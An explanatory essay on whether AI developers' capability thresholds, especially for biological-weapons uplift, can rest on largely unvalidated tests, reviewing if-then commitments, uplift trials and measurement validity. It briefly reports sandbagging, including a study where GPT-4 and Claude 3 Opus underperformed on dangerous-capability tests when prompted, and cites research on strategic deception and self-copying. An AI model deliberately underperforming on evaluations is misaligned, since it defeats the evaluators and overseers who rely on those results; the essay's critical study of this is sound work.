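# Justifying AI capability thresholds that rest on unvalidated tests

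## What an if-then threshold is and what it means for its test to be unvalidated

Several AI developers have promised, in varying terms, that if one of their models can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, they will not release it until safeguards against that use are in place. Such a promise is usually called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if they are not. The capability threshold is the level of capability that triggers the "then" part. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, and a regulator can in principle enforce one.

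Somebody then has to find out whether the "if" part is true. Karnofsky's primer describes the experiment that would come closest to settling this. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise, give all of them basic equipment, textbooks and search engines, give half of them the AI model as well, and count how many in each group produced and released the weapon. Nobody is going to run that experiment, so developers use substitute tests, such as sets of hard biology questions. For the most part, nobody has shown how closely the results of these tests track what the experiment would find.

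### From a test score to a safeguard

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and its developer delays the release to build better safeguards. That decision links four things, each of which needs its own evidence: the test score, the capability, harm in the world, and the safeguard that the commitment requires.

The evidence for the score has to show that 80 percent is about the best the model can do. Different prompts, extra training or access to web search can raise a result a good deal, and a model may recognise a test and underperform on it, which researchers call sandbagging. The score can also be too high if the answers leaked into the training data and the model memorised them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, staff test a version of the model that almost never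 refuses, at its most capable settings, and still treat any single result as a lower bound.

Inferring capability from a score is harder. A troubleshooting question comes from someone who already knows what to ask. A novice may not know, and may lack the manual skill to act on a good answer. The most helpful evidence would be an uplift study, a trial that measures how much better people do a task with the model's help than with the other resources they have. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimates that a well-powered uplift study costs millions of dollars, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for developing a question set. SecureBio expects researchers to repeat such trials perhaps once a year, much less often than new models appear. It wrote the piece to defend question-based tests, but still calls the link between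 scores and potential for harm "poorly understood".

The next step is from capability to harm. A well-coached novice still needs materials, somewhere to work and a way to release the result. Karnofsky grants that tight enough controls on precursor materials or DNA synthesis could make a weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to labs and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. Good evidence about this step would cover how many people would try, where they would get stuck, and how much of the obstacle the model removes. Fortunately, there is no record of such attacks to learn from, so developers use threat models, which are detailed accounts of how an attack could unfold and rest largely on expert judgment.

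The last link, to the safeguard, raises two questions. The first is whether the safeguard works. Developers can gather evidence on this before anything goes wrong by hiring a red team to try to get past the model's refusals, or by testing the security around its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), since a thief who stole them could remove the refusals. The second is whether the expected harm is large enough to warrant the safeguard, which depends on how much risk the developer is willing to accept. Few developers specify how much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' published frameworks and gave each less than 25 percent for defining a risk tolerance.

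The evidence is weakest for the steps from test score to capability and from capability to harm. People who call the tests unvalidated mostly mean the first step, though the second is probably no better supported.

### What validity means, and what it leaves open

The vocabulary for this comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities and traits. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The paper defines a criterion as something a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook, and a construct as a property a tester can measure only indirectly, such as mathematical reasoning. The ability to help a novice make a weapon is a construct more for practical reasons than conceptual ones, since Karnofsky's idealised experiment would come close to observing it.

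Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct. It applies to a particular interpretation of the score, so one test can support a modest claim but not an ambitious one. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is decent evidence that the system can also do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because that claim goes much further beyond what was measured and so needs more evidence. An unvalidated test is one whose score people interpret in a way that nobody has adequately checked. It isn't necessarily a bad test, since the interpretation could turn out to be right.

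Reliability is different from validity. A test is reliable if it gives about the same result when someone repeats it, perhaps with new questions or another grader. The cut score is the result at which a developer or regulator treats the capability threshold as reached.

A test can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a learner gets 44 of 50 questions right on a written driving test on Monday and 43 on a different version on Thursday, and other learners' scores are just as steady. The test is reliable, but it may still be a poor measure of safe driving, because a person can know every road sign and still tailgate. Checking its validity would require comparing scores with crash records.

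Suppose someone compares driving test scores with crash records and finds that crashes fall steadily as scores rise, across the whole scale. The test is then valid for predicting crashes, but the records don't determine the pass mark. Raising it from 40 to 45 keeps some dangerous drivers off the road and some harmless ones too. Where to set it depends on how bad a crash is compared with being unable to drive to work, and data about the test can't settle that.

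AI developers have both problems at once. The industry accepts the first in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from a body that the leading developers set up, treats the validity of findings as a key consideration for every method of assessment. OpenAI's framework provides for "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or wet-lab studies, to check what its cheaper automated tests found. The automated tests have "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. These are cut scores, and it's hard to decide where to set them. Luca Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) describes an earlier OpenAI study in which experts graded participants' answers to written tasks about biological threats. A grade of 8 out of 10 counted as a sign of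 increased concern. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had picked the 8 fairly arbitrarily and that results depended heavily on who did the grading.

Developers can partly work around this. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a developer unable to turn its threshold into a score could instead set a lower bound, a result that would require it to reassess the model's capabilities and risks. A developer can also leave a buffer, so that safeguards start when the capability looks near, before it is clearly present. But the developer then has to choose the size of the buffer. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped a fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how wide it should be.

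### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

A developer can use a test result to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability (rule-out) or that it has the capability (rule-in). Few tests are good for both. Most common tests are deliberately easier than the real task. Karnofsky reasons in his primer that if a model answers chemistry and biology questions worse than a person working without a model, it would be unlikely to replace an expert adviser on weapons. Failing an easy test is reassuring about the harder task, but passing proves little because plenty of harmless models would pass too.

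To illustrate the asymmetry, suppose that 10 of every 100 models could really coach a novice, and that all 10 pass a biology quiz, as do 72 of the 90 harmless models. Any model that fails is then harmless, but only 10 of the 82 that pass are dangerous. A pass therefore raises the developer's estimate that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to only about 12 percent, which is a weak reason to hold back a product.

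Righetti describes the same pattern in a series of harder tests. The UK government's AI Safety Institute had experts write questions that a web search would not easily answer, and leading models did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour for each question and could look up anything online. This showed that the models knew a lot, but lab work also requires adapting a procedure to a particular bench and fixing it when it fails. FutureHouse, an AI-for-science organisation, tested that kind of troubleshooting and found models well below the level of PhD researchers, which in 2024 looked like grounds for a rule-out. The human participants could use tools and the models could not, however, so the test may have understated the models' ability. Even if the models had passed, a sceptic could have replied that a novice wouldn't know what to ask or how to use a pipette.

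The test Righetti ranks highest is a randomised trial in which non-experts get $50,000, a garage-style lab and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half of them have an AI mentor and half have only the internet. He could imagine experts and decision-makers agreeing that a model that passed such a test poses massive risks, but he admits people would still disagree about who counts as a non-expert and whether a success rate of 5 percent or 50 percent should cause alarm.

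Ruling out a capability also depends on assumptions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two: that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability itself. The first assumption could fail in the invented quiz if the testers prompt badly or some models hold back. If 2 of the 10 dangerous models fail along with 18 harmless ones, then 10 percent of the models that failed are dangerous. That is the same as the estimate before anyone ran the quiz, so the quiz is worthless for ruling anything out. SecureBio points out that in biology a mistaken rule-out is far worse than a false alarm.

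As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and developers can become unable to show either that a model has a capability or that it lacks it. In August, for example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, though it had not found that the model had the capability.

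### Who sets the thresholds

The best-known thresholds come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their weapons thresholds are similar. Anthropic's covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that give novices enough meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to enable them to create known biological or chemical threats. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models that give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Because Google's threshold includes the resulting harm, it takes more steps to infer from a test score that a model has reached it.

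None of these definitions contains a test or a number, and they depend heavily on words like "significantly" and "meaningfully". Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and Anthropic writes that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI already treats two released models as High in the biological and chemical domain and applies the corresponding safeguards, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*.

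The practice has spread beyond three companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. Governments have built on these policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also lists New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that drew on company frameworks.

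All of this is happening while the tests remain largely unvalidated, and researchers disagree about whether a threshold can guide decisions well before then. Some hold that developers should commit now and act on imperfect tests, because dangerous capabilities may arrive before good tests do. Critics answer that a threshold based on an unvalidated test is arbitrary, and that it can give false reassurance or impose heavy burdens without improving safety. Others take a middle position and accept commitments now if developers state the assumptions that connect test scores to harm and check them on a schedule.

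## The case for acting on imperfect tests now

The people who first proposed if-then commitments knew that the tests were poor. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which uses an early name for such commitments, argues that a developer who makes further progress conditional on tests will stop when dangerous capabilities appear and continue when the worry was overblown, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" METR was unsure whether anyone could build tests that catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms, but still thought the policies were a clear improvement on the status quo.

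Karnofsky, METR's collaborator on the idea, made the fullest case for it in three Carnegie papers in late 2024. He discloses in each that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He began working at Anthropic full time the following month, according to his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he also writes that METR's early language overstated how much capability tests would reveal. In 2024 he concluded that critics should tolerate vague company policies as long as the companies keep improving them. That conclusion suits Anthropic and OpenAI, so his premises should be checked carefully.

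### Why Karnofsky would not wait for better tests

Managing the risk of AI-assisted weapons properly would require knowing which steps of weapons production a model can help with, for which people and which weapons, by how much, and how to recognise a model that can give this help. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that the worry is about future systems. Researchers have neither such systems to examine nor past attacks to learn from. He thinks solid, quantified answers may not be available until models that clearly pose the risk exist, and by then the risk may already be significant.

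Other industries do have such answers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quantifies the risk from power plants, but only for a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. The Food and Drug Administration generally requires studies of a drug's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. AI has a much longer and vaguer list of possible harms, and experts disagree about many of them. Karnofsky expects that agreeing on the risks and building solid practices around them could take decades, as he says it did elsewhere.

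AI developers build and release products without first completing a rigorous analysis of what their systems can do or how they work inside. Some people conclude that AI development should stop until risk management can offer high assurance, and others that governments should hold off on regulation until the science is mature. Karnofsky thinks both positions look less appealing and less realistic given that the wait could last decades.

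He concludes that a company that declines to make a rough commitment will probably not make a rigorous one instead, and will mostly put off managing the risk until the risk is much clearer. He therefore recommends what he calls early release and iteration, in which a company publishes a rough version, uses it and fixes what goes wrong, as software companies do with products. The first company frameworks fit this description. OpenAI labelled its own "Beta" and called its thresholds speculative, and Google DeepMind described its framework as exploratory and expected it to change significantly.

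METR's reasons are more about what happens inside companies and between people who disagree. In his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) said that METR's policy team, which he led, had spent about two years working out what to use dangerous-capability tests for. One answer was to use them to trigger security requirements. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who think they are far off can accept the same commitment, because the sceptics expect it never to require anything beyond testing.

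Painter also thinks that commitments change who gets hired. Without a commitment, a company's leaders may see model development as essential to the business and security as nice to have but unrelated. A commitment means that unfinished security work could delay the next model, so they put more people on it. He says he has seen this happen. Anthropic (2026), which announces the third version of the company's policy, reports that the policy had the same effect there. To meet its own standard, the company developed more accurate classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content), and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025.

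A commitment like this is a forcing function, and it can work even when the test is bad, as long as staff believe the threshold is coming. The evidence comes from people with a stake in the policies, and there is no similar company without a commitment to serve as a comparison. But the mechanism is plausible and Anthropic's example is specific, so this is probably the best-supported part of the case.

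Karnofsky also claims that using imperfect practices could be the fastest way to gather the data that rigorous research needs. This seems right for some kinds of data. A company that runs a classifier learns how often it blocks legitimate customers, and one that runs a test learns what the test costs and where graders disagree.

Committing to a threshold now seems unlikely to directly produce the data that would validate its test. Crash records can validate a driving test because people who pass it go on to drive. Developers also release models that stay below a weapons threshold, but attacks are so rare that several years without one would reveal little about whether the threshold was in the right place. Models above the threshold get safeguards, so nobody observes what users would have done without them. A commitment can still help indirectly by giving a company a reason to pay for a study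 it would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic says it supported an extensive wet-lab trial to get more evidence than its quick tests could give.

### What a good threshold needs

When Karnofsky wrote, companies had published their capability thresholds without explaining how they had arrived at them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria for choosing them:

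- There is a plausible account of how a widely available model with the capability would add to the risks that society already faces.
- The safeguards could be difficult to put in place. If they are quick and cheap, a developer can adopt them as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible, and has no need for a threshold.
- Without the safeguards, the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe that costs more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one that costs more than $10 billion.
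- The description of the capability is specific enough to guide the design of a very demanding test, which he calls a limit eval.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion excludes the most candidates. In principle, it requires the expected damage that safeguards prevent to outweigh their downsides, including the benefits people lose when a useful product arrives late. The damage also has to remain high after society has reacted. A model that is very good at fraud might not qualify, because early cases could lead banks to invest in better detection before losses grew too large.

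Karnofsky proposes six candidate thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two cyberattacks, and the others persuasion and the automation of AI research. Some are better supported than others. For a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon, he cites estimates that COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars in lost output. For a model that finds software vulnerabilities much faster than people do, he cites the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused about $10 billion in damage. He notes that many years have no comparable attack and that further analysis may show heavy safeguards aren't justified.

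He acknowledges that this work is preliminary. None of the threat models behind the six thresholds had been written up in an in-depth public report, and the words "nontrivial" and "substantial" have no numbers attached. The criteria sensibly describe what a good threshold would need, but they don't establish that any of the six meets them.

### The limit eval

A limit eval is the hardest test of a capability that someone could, in principle, run within a year or so and use to make decisions. For the novice threshold, the model might have to help an amateur complete a safe task that is as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. For one of the cyber thresholds, experts like those in a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to attempt very difficult attacks on organisations that had agreed to be targets.

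Describing such a test forces a developer to say what it means by "meaningful" help. The notes to *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), the primer that introduced the novice example, give illustrative figures. The novice has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with, and the model crosses the threshold if it gives this person, for instance, a better than 10 percent chance of success. Someone who thinks 10 percent is too high can at least propose another figure.

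Limit evals are too slow and expensive to run on every model, so Karnofsky wants developers to design cheaper tests of the skills a model would need to pass them. Suppose that coaching an amateur requires working out from a photograph why an experiment is failing. A model that can't do this would presumably fail the limit eval too, so its developer can rule the capability out without a long laboratory study. The primer suggests having human experts coach novices over a chat service to find such skills, then turning the transcripts into automated questions.

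The reasoning depends on the skill being necessary, which is easy to misjudge because users have other sources of help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave some laboratory novices access to AI models and the internet, and others the internet alone. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A novice who can compare their own flask with one in a video may not need a model that can interpret photographs. A test designer therefore has to argue that a person would fail even with the model and every other available resource, which is harder than arguing that the model would fail alone.

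A model that passes the limit eval might still be unable to cause harm in practice, since real attackers don't work in the controlled conditions of a test. But nobody has a harder practical test to give it. Karnofsky thinks a developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and adopt the costly safeguards.

This rule applies when the evidence can't settle the question. If it holds back a harmless product, the developer and its customers bear the delay. The rule makes sense if the potential damage is as large as the damage criterion requires. If the damage estimates are far too high, it imposes a heavy burden for little benefit, and passing the limit eval would not reveal the error.

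### Measurement that no decision depends on

An alternative is to invest in rigorous measurement first and decide later how to respond to the results. Supporters of early commitments object that the results may come too late and that nobody would be obliged to act on them.

The trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates the delay. From late June to late August 2025, 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved a type of virus that researchers commonly use to deliver genes. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet, which was not a significant difference. The paper is dated February 2026, about six months after the experiment ended. Anthropic says wet-lab studies generally have this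 problem, because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. If a developer waits for each result before deciding on safeguards, it will already have replaced the tested models by the time it decides.

Suppose instead that the AI group had done ten times better. Without a prior commitment or a law, no developer would have had to change anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this among the ways testing can fail, since other priorities can override accurate results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper by practitioners at the testing company Pattern Labs, advises developers to specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it.

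Part of Gekker and colleagues' reason is that the decision determines what to measure. They imagine an official who worries that software developers at power plants or similar sites could use AI to attack their own workplaces. These insiders already know something about the network, so testing whether a model can gather information about it from outside would be largely wasted effort. Gekker and colleagues also want thresholds that let experts readily agree on whether a result crosses them. A dispute about definitions does much less harm while a test is being designed than when a release depends on the outcome. Experts would have trouble agreeing on company thresholds that contain words like "significantly", so tying a test to a decision doesn't by itself produce a usable threshold.

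Slow, careful studies are still worth doing, and the complaint about measurement goes too far if it implies otherwise. When Hong and colleagues ran their trial, leading models were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks, yet they made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the work. That result helps in interpreting question-based tests of later models, even though the models in the trial are out of date. A late result can also correct a commitment that is already in force. Karnofsky presents early commitments as a complement to research, and the evidence supports that view better than it supports choosing one over the other.

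### Is "better than nothing" good enough?

If the alternative to a rough threshold is no threshold, that is a reason to adopt some threshold, but not much of a reason to adopt any particular one. A developer could require safeguards once a model enables 1 in 100 novices to succeed, or only once it enables half of them. Both rules might be better than none, but they would impose very different burdens and let through very different models. A rule can also be worse than none if it delays a valuable product and prevents little harm. Karnofsky accepts much of this. He writes in his primer that the wisdom of any commitment depends on the specifics of the risk, and then provisionally assumes a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

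The argument that imperfect thresholds are better than none was also more persuasive in 2024 than it is now. METR quotes two newer sets of rules. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks it makes them publish. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A large developer covered by these rules can no longer choose to have no thresholds, so it has to defend its thresholds against alternatives.

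Even in 2024, governments had options that didn't require setting a precise capability threshold. Karnofsky suggests three: requiring companies to publish practices with certain general features, such as outside audits; creating institutes that can issue advice but have limited powers; and passing laws that guide courts in cases of actual or imminent harm. A company could also apply strict safeguards to all its leading models without determining which ones are dangerous, although it would then bear the cost of safeguarding harmless models too.

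#### False reassurance

A rough threshold could make people feel safer than they should. In early 2025, Painter worried about how companies communicate their results. A developer may describe what it found in some exploratory tests, and readers may take this as a demonstration that the model is below the threshold. A real demonstration would involve giving the model progressively harder tasks until it failed. Painter feared that as such tasks became harder to devise, companies would make "half-spirited" efforts to show that their models lacked capabilities they actually had.

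Companies can also have a financial reason to find that a model is below the threshold. GovAI reports that one justification for Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite was that the old version had created this incentive. Reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The more a commitment requires of a company once a threshold is reached, the stronger this incentive becomes.

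Good studies can be misread in the same way. The headline result of the trial by Hong and colleagues sounds reassuring, but so few people in either group finished that a difference would have been hard to detect. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI access lowering the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

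The harm from false reassurance depends on what people would have done without it. If a company would have released the model anyway, a misleading test result changes little. It does more damage if a regulator or the company's own security staff would have been cautious but relax because of it. Painter's remedy was much more outside review of the tests and of how companies interpret them. Some of this now happens. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or parts of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. Their titles refer to sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but not to biological weapons.

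#### Crowding out stricter rules

Voluntary thresholds might also take the place of better rules. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* lists the objections that such policies relieve the pressure to regulate, shift the burden of proof onto people concerned about safety, and amount to a promissory note. METR edited its 2023 post after readers raised a similar concern, and the edited version says METR does not intend the policies to replace regulation. Karnofsky's primer says developers should ultimately face stricter rules than they would set for themselves, and treats voluntary commitments as a way to find out which rules are practical.

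California, New York and the EU have all adopted laws that drew on company policies, which is evidence so far against the claim that those policies would prevent legislation. It is harder to rule out that the policies made the laws weaker. California's SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds, much as the voluntary policies did. Without the companies' approach to copy, legislators might have written something stricter or passed nothing, and there is no way to observe which.

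#### Judging a framework by its revisions

Karnofsky expects early commitments to be poorly justified, so his main reply to critics is that they should look instead at how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its key open questions and eventually resolves them. When he proposed this in December 2024, he acknowledged that there had been few public updates.

Companies have since done better at updating their policies frequently. All twelve policies in METR's December 2025 survey provide for updates, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the latest in a series that began with version 1.0 in September 2023. But frequency is a weak measure, because a revision that loosens a commitment counts as much as one that tightens it.

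A company's record of answering its own open questions is more informative, and outsiders can check it. Anthropic's first policy, for example, left largely undefined the safeguards for the most capable future models, which the company committed to defining later. In February 2026 it wrote that they were still largely undefined, and that the strong safeguards it had outlined might be impossible without collective action. It then restructured the policy. By Karnofsky's standard, Anthropic has done well at revising its framework but poorly at resolving one of its most important questions.

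## The case that these thresholds are arbitrary

The strongest argument that capability thresholds are arbitrary comes from researchers who study measurement. They think many AI tests have not been shown to measure the capability the developer is worried about, and a company can revise its framework every few months without ever finding out whether its tests do. Their work implies that developers often lack good evidence for putting a threshold anywhere near where it is. This objection goes further than the point that nearly any threshold could be slightly higher or lower.

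### The missing definition

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly and that people define differently, such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who test generative AI face the same task and should borrow the same method. It has four levels:

- The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a term.
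- The systematised concept is one explicit definition. It specifies what an observer should look for and how those observations combine into a measurement.
- The instrument is whatever produces the numbers, such as a set of questions, a guide for graders and a rule for adding up the grades.
- The measurement is the result, such as a score of 80 percent.

The companies' weapons thresholds roughly describe "meaningful uplift to a novice", a background concept that covers many different cases. The novice could be a school leaver or a chemical engineer who has never worked with microbes. The model could make this person more likely to succeed, or only faster. Its help might seem meaningful compared with a library but trivial compared with last year's models.

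A more precisely defined threshold might be based on how much an AI model raises the chance that someone with a degree but no laboratory training completes a specified harmless task within six months and on $50,000, compared with the same person using the tools of 2021. Observers would record which stages each participant completed. They would also need a rule for combining the stages, and the choice of rule can determine the result.

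Suppose a task has five stages. Without the model, a novice has a 50 percent chance of getting through each of the first four and a 2 percent chance of getting through the last. The model raises each of those 50 percent chances to 90 percent and doesn't help with the last stage. The average success rate per stage then rises from 40 to 72 percent. But if the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five rises from about 0.1 percent to 1.3 percent, which can be described as a tenfold increase or as an increase of about one percentage point. Somebody has to choose between these descriptions before anyone can judge whether the uplift is meaningful.

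According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often appear to go straight from a broad concept to a test for it, without first defining the concept precisely. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models stereotype people. The designers of both started from a general definition of a stereotype and relied on crowdworkers to apply it, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts.

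The published weapons thresholds make it easy to take the same jump from vague wording to a test score. They use words like "significantly" and "meaningful", and the next thing a reader can inspect is often a score on a question set. To connect the two, the people who wrote and graded the questions had to imagine a novice. Developers don't skip the definition entirely, since OpenAI at least names a point of comparison. Karnofsky's illustrative figures for his amateur, used in the example above, come close to a systematised concept.

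Writing the definition down also lets more people argue about it. Someone who teaches laboratory technique may have a well-founded view on whether six months is realistic, but is unlikely to find that assumption if it exists only in a grading script. Wallach and colleagues consider this wider participation one of their framework's two main benefits. The other is rigour, because the framework provides several ways to check whether the definition and the instrument are valid.

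### What evidence of validity would involve

Once there is a definition, researchers can check a test against it. Salaudeen and colleagues describe five main kinds of validity, and a dangerous-capability test would have to meet a different requirement for each.

Content validity is how well a test covers what it is meant to measure. A test of laboratory troubleshooting questions leaves out planning the work, obtaining materials and the manual skill to follow instructions. To show that the test covers enough, a developer could list the steps in its threat model and match questions to each, or explain why any step without questions doesn't matter.

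A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an already validated standard or predict a later outcome. For weapons, the natural standard is an uplift trial. But a trial of one model shows the outcome for only one test score. To show that a score of 80 percent predicts more success among novices than a score of 60 percent, researchers would need trials of several models with different abilities, and even one good trial is expensive.

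Construct validity has three parts in this scheme. The scoring should reflect how the capability is structured, which was the difficulty with the five stages. Separate tests of the same capability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and a test should distinguish that capability from others (discriminant validity). If a weapons test ranks models exactly as a general science exam does, it may be measuring general scientific knowledge.

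External validity is whether a result carries over to other settings. Participants in a trial work under supervision, on a harmless task, in a laboratory that someone else has equipped. A real attacker would have to work in secret, and might be more motivated or much worse equipped.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use a test. If a high score triggers expensive safeguards, the developer has a reason to prefer low scores, so evidence of validity gathered before anything depended on the score may no longer hold.

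No developer could collect all this evidence before its next release. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that validation takes many rounds, and note that researchers are still trying to improve intelligence tests after more than a century. Wallach and colleagues want a higher standard of evidence for high-stakes uses of measurements, which would include deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a weapon. But they admit that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough. Measurement research can therefore show that a test has little support, but it doesn't determine how much support a test needs before a developer may act on it.

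### What reviewers of the evidence found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers design benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. After a keyword search and automated screening, 29 experts examined the 445 papers that met the review's criteria. About 78 percent of these papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

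Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This omission is particularly serious for a cut score. If the cut score is 80 and a model scores 79, nobody can tell whether the model is really below it without knowing how much the score would vary if the test were repeated.

These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues studied academic benchmarks for skills such as reasoning and code generation, so the weapons tests that developers run internally could be better or worse.

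Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks. Because they looked specifically for criticism, their review is better evidence of how tests fail than of how often. In one case, a program that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy had learned to spot the chest drains used to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20 percent when researchers removed the images with drains. In another case, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on dangerous-capability tests, and the models did so while still performing well on harmless ones.

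Regulators already rely on such tests. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be central to how the EU decides which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under its AI Act. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this classification may become meaningless and create a false sense of security if nobody checks that the benchmarks measure the risk.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the model rankings from the 48 usable benchmarks. Capability benchmarks mostly agreed, but a reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly. In one subset of benchmarks, a shared scoring format (such as multiple choice) predicted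 agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

BBQ, a common test of social bias, is a good example. One question describes Maria and John as often going to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered, and a model can miss this through prejudice or poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

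These results are partly encouraging for weapons tests, because those tests measure capabilities and capability benchmarks ranked models fairly consistently. But a model that reaches the cut score on a biology test may simply be better at nearly everything, and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability. They also caution that safety benchmarks may agree weakly more because the concepts they test are broad than because the tests are badly made.

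#### A risk with no gold standard

Loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system, is even harder to test for. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it among the risks that developers must assess. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself. Some studies covered more than one property, which made 25 combinations of study and property. Three of the paper's authors independently graded each combination for construct, content and external validity.

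They judged construct validity reasonable in seven of the 25 cases, content validity in one and external validity in none. Overall, they called loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. The label is not a probability estimate, and the evidence concerns models available by mid-2025.

Uuk and colleagues left out criterion validity because there are no gold-standard measures of these properties. To check a test of strategic deception against the truth, researchers would need another trusted way to tell whether a model deceives strategically. Uuk and colleagues' own method has the same problem. They acknowledge that nobody can validate their rules for turning grades into a verdict without independently knowing how plausible loss of control is.

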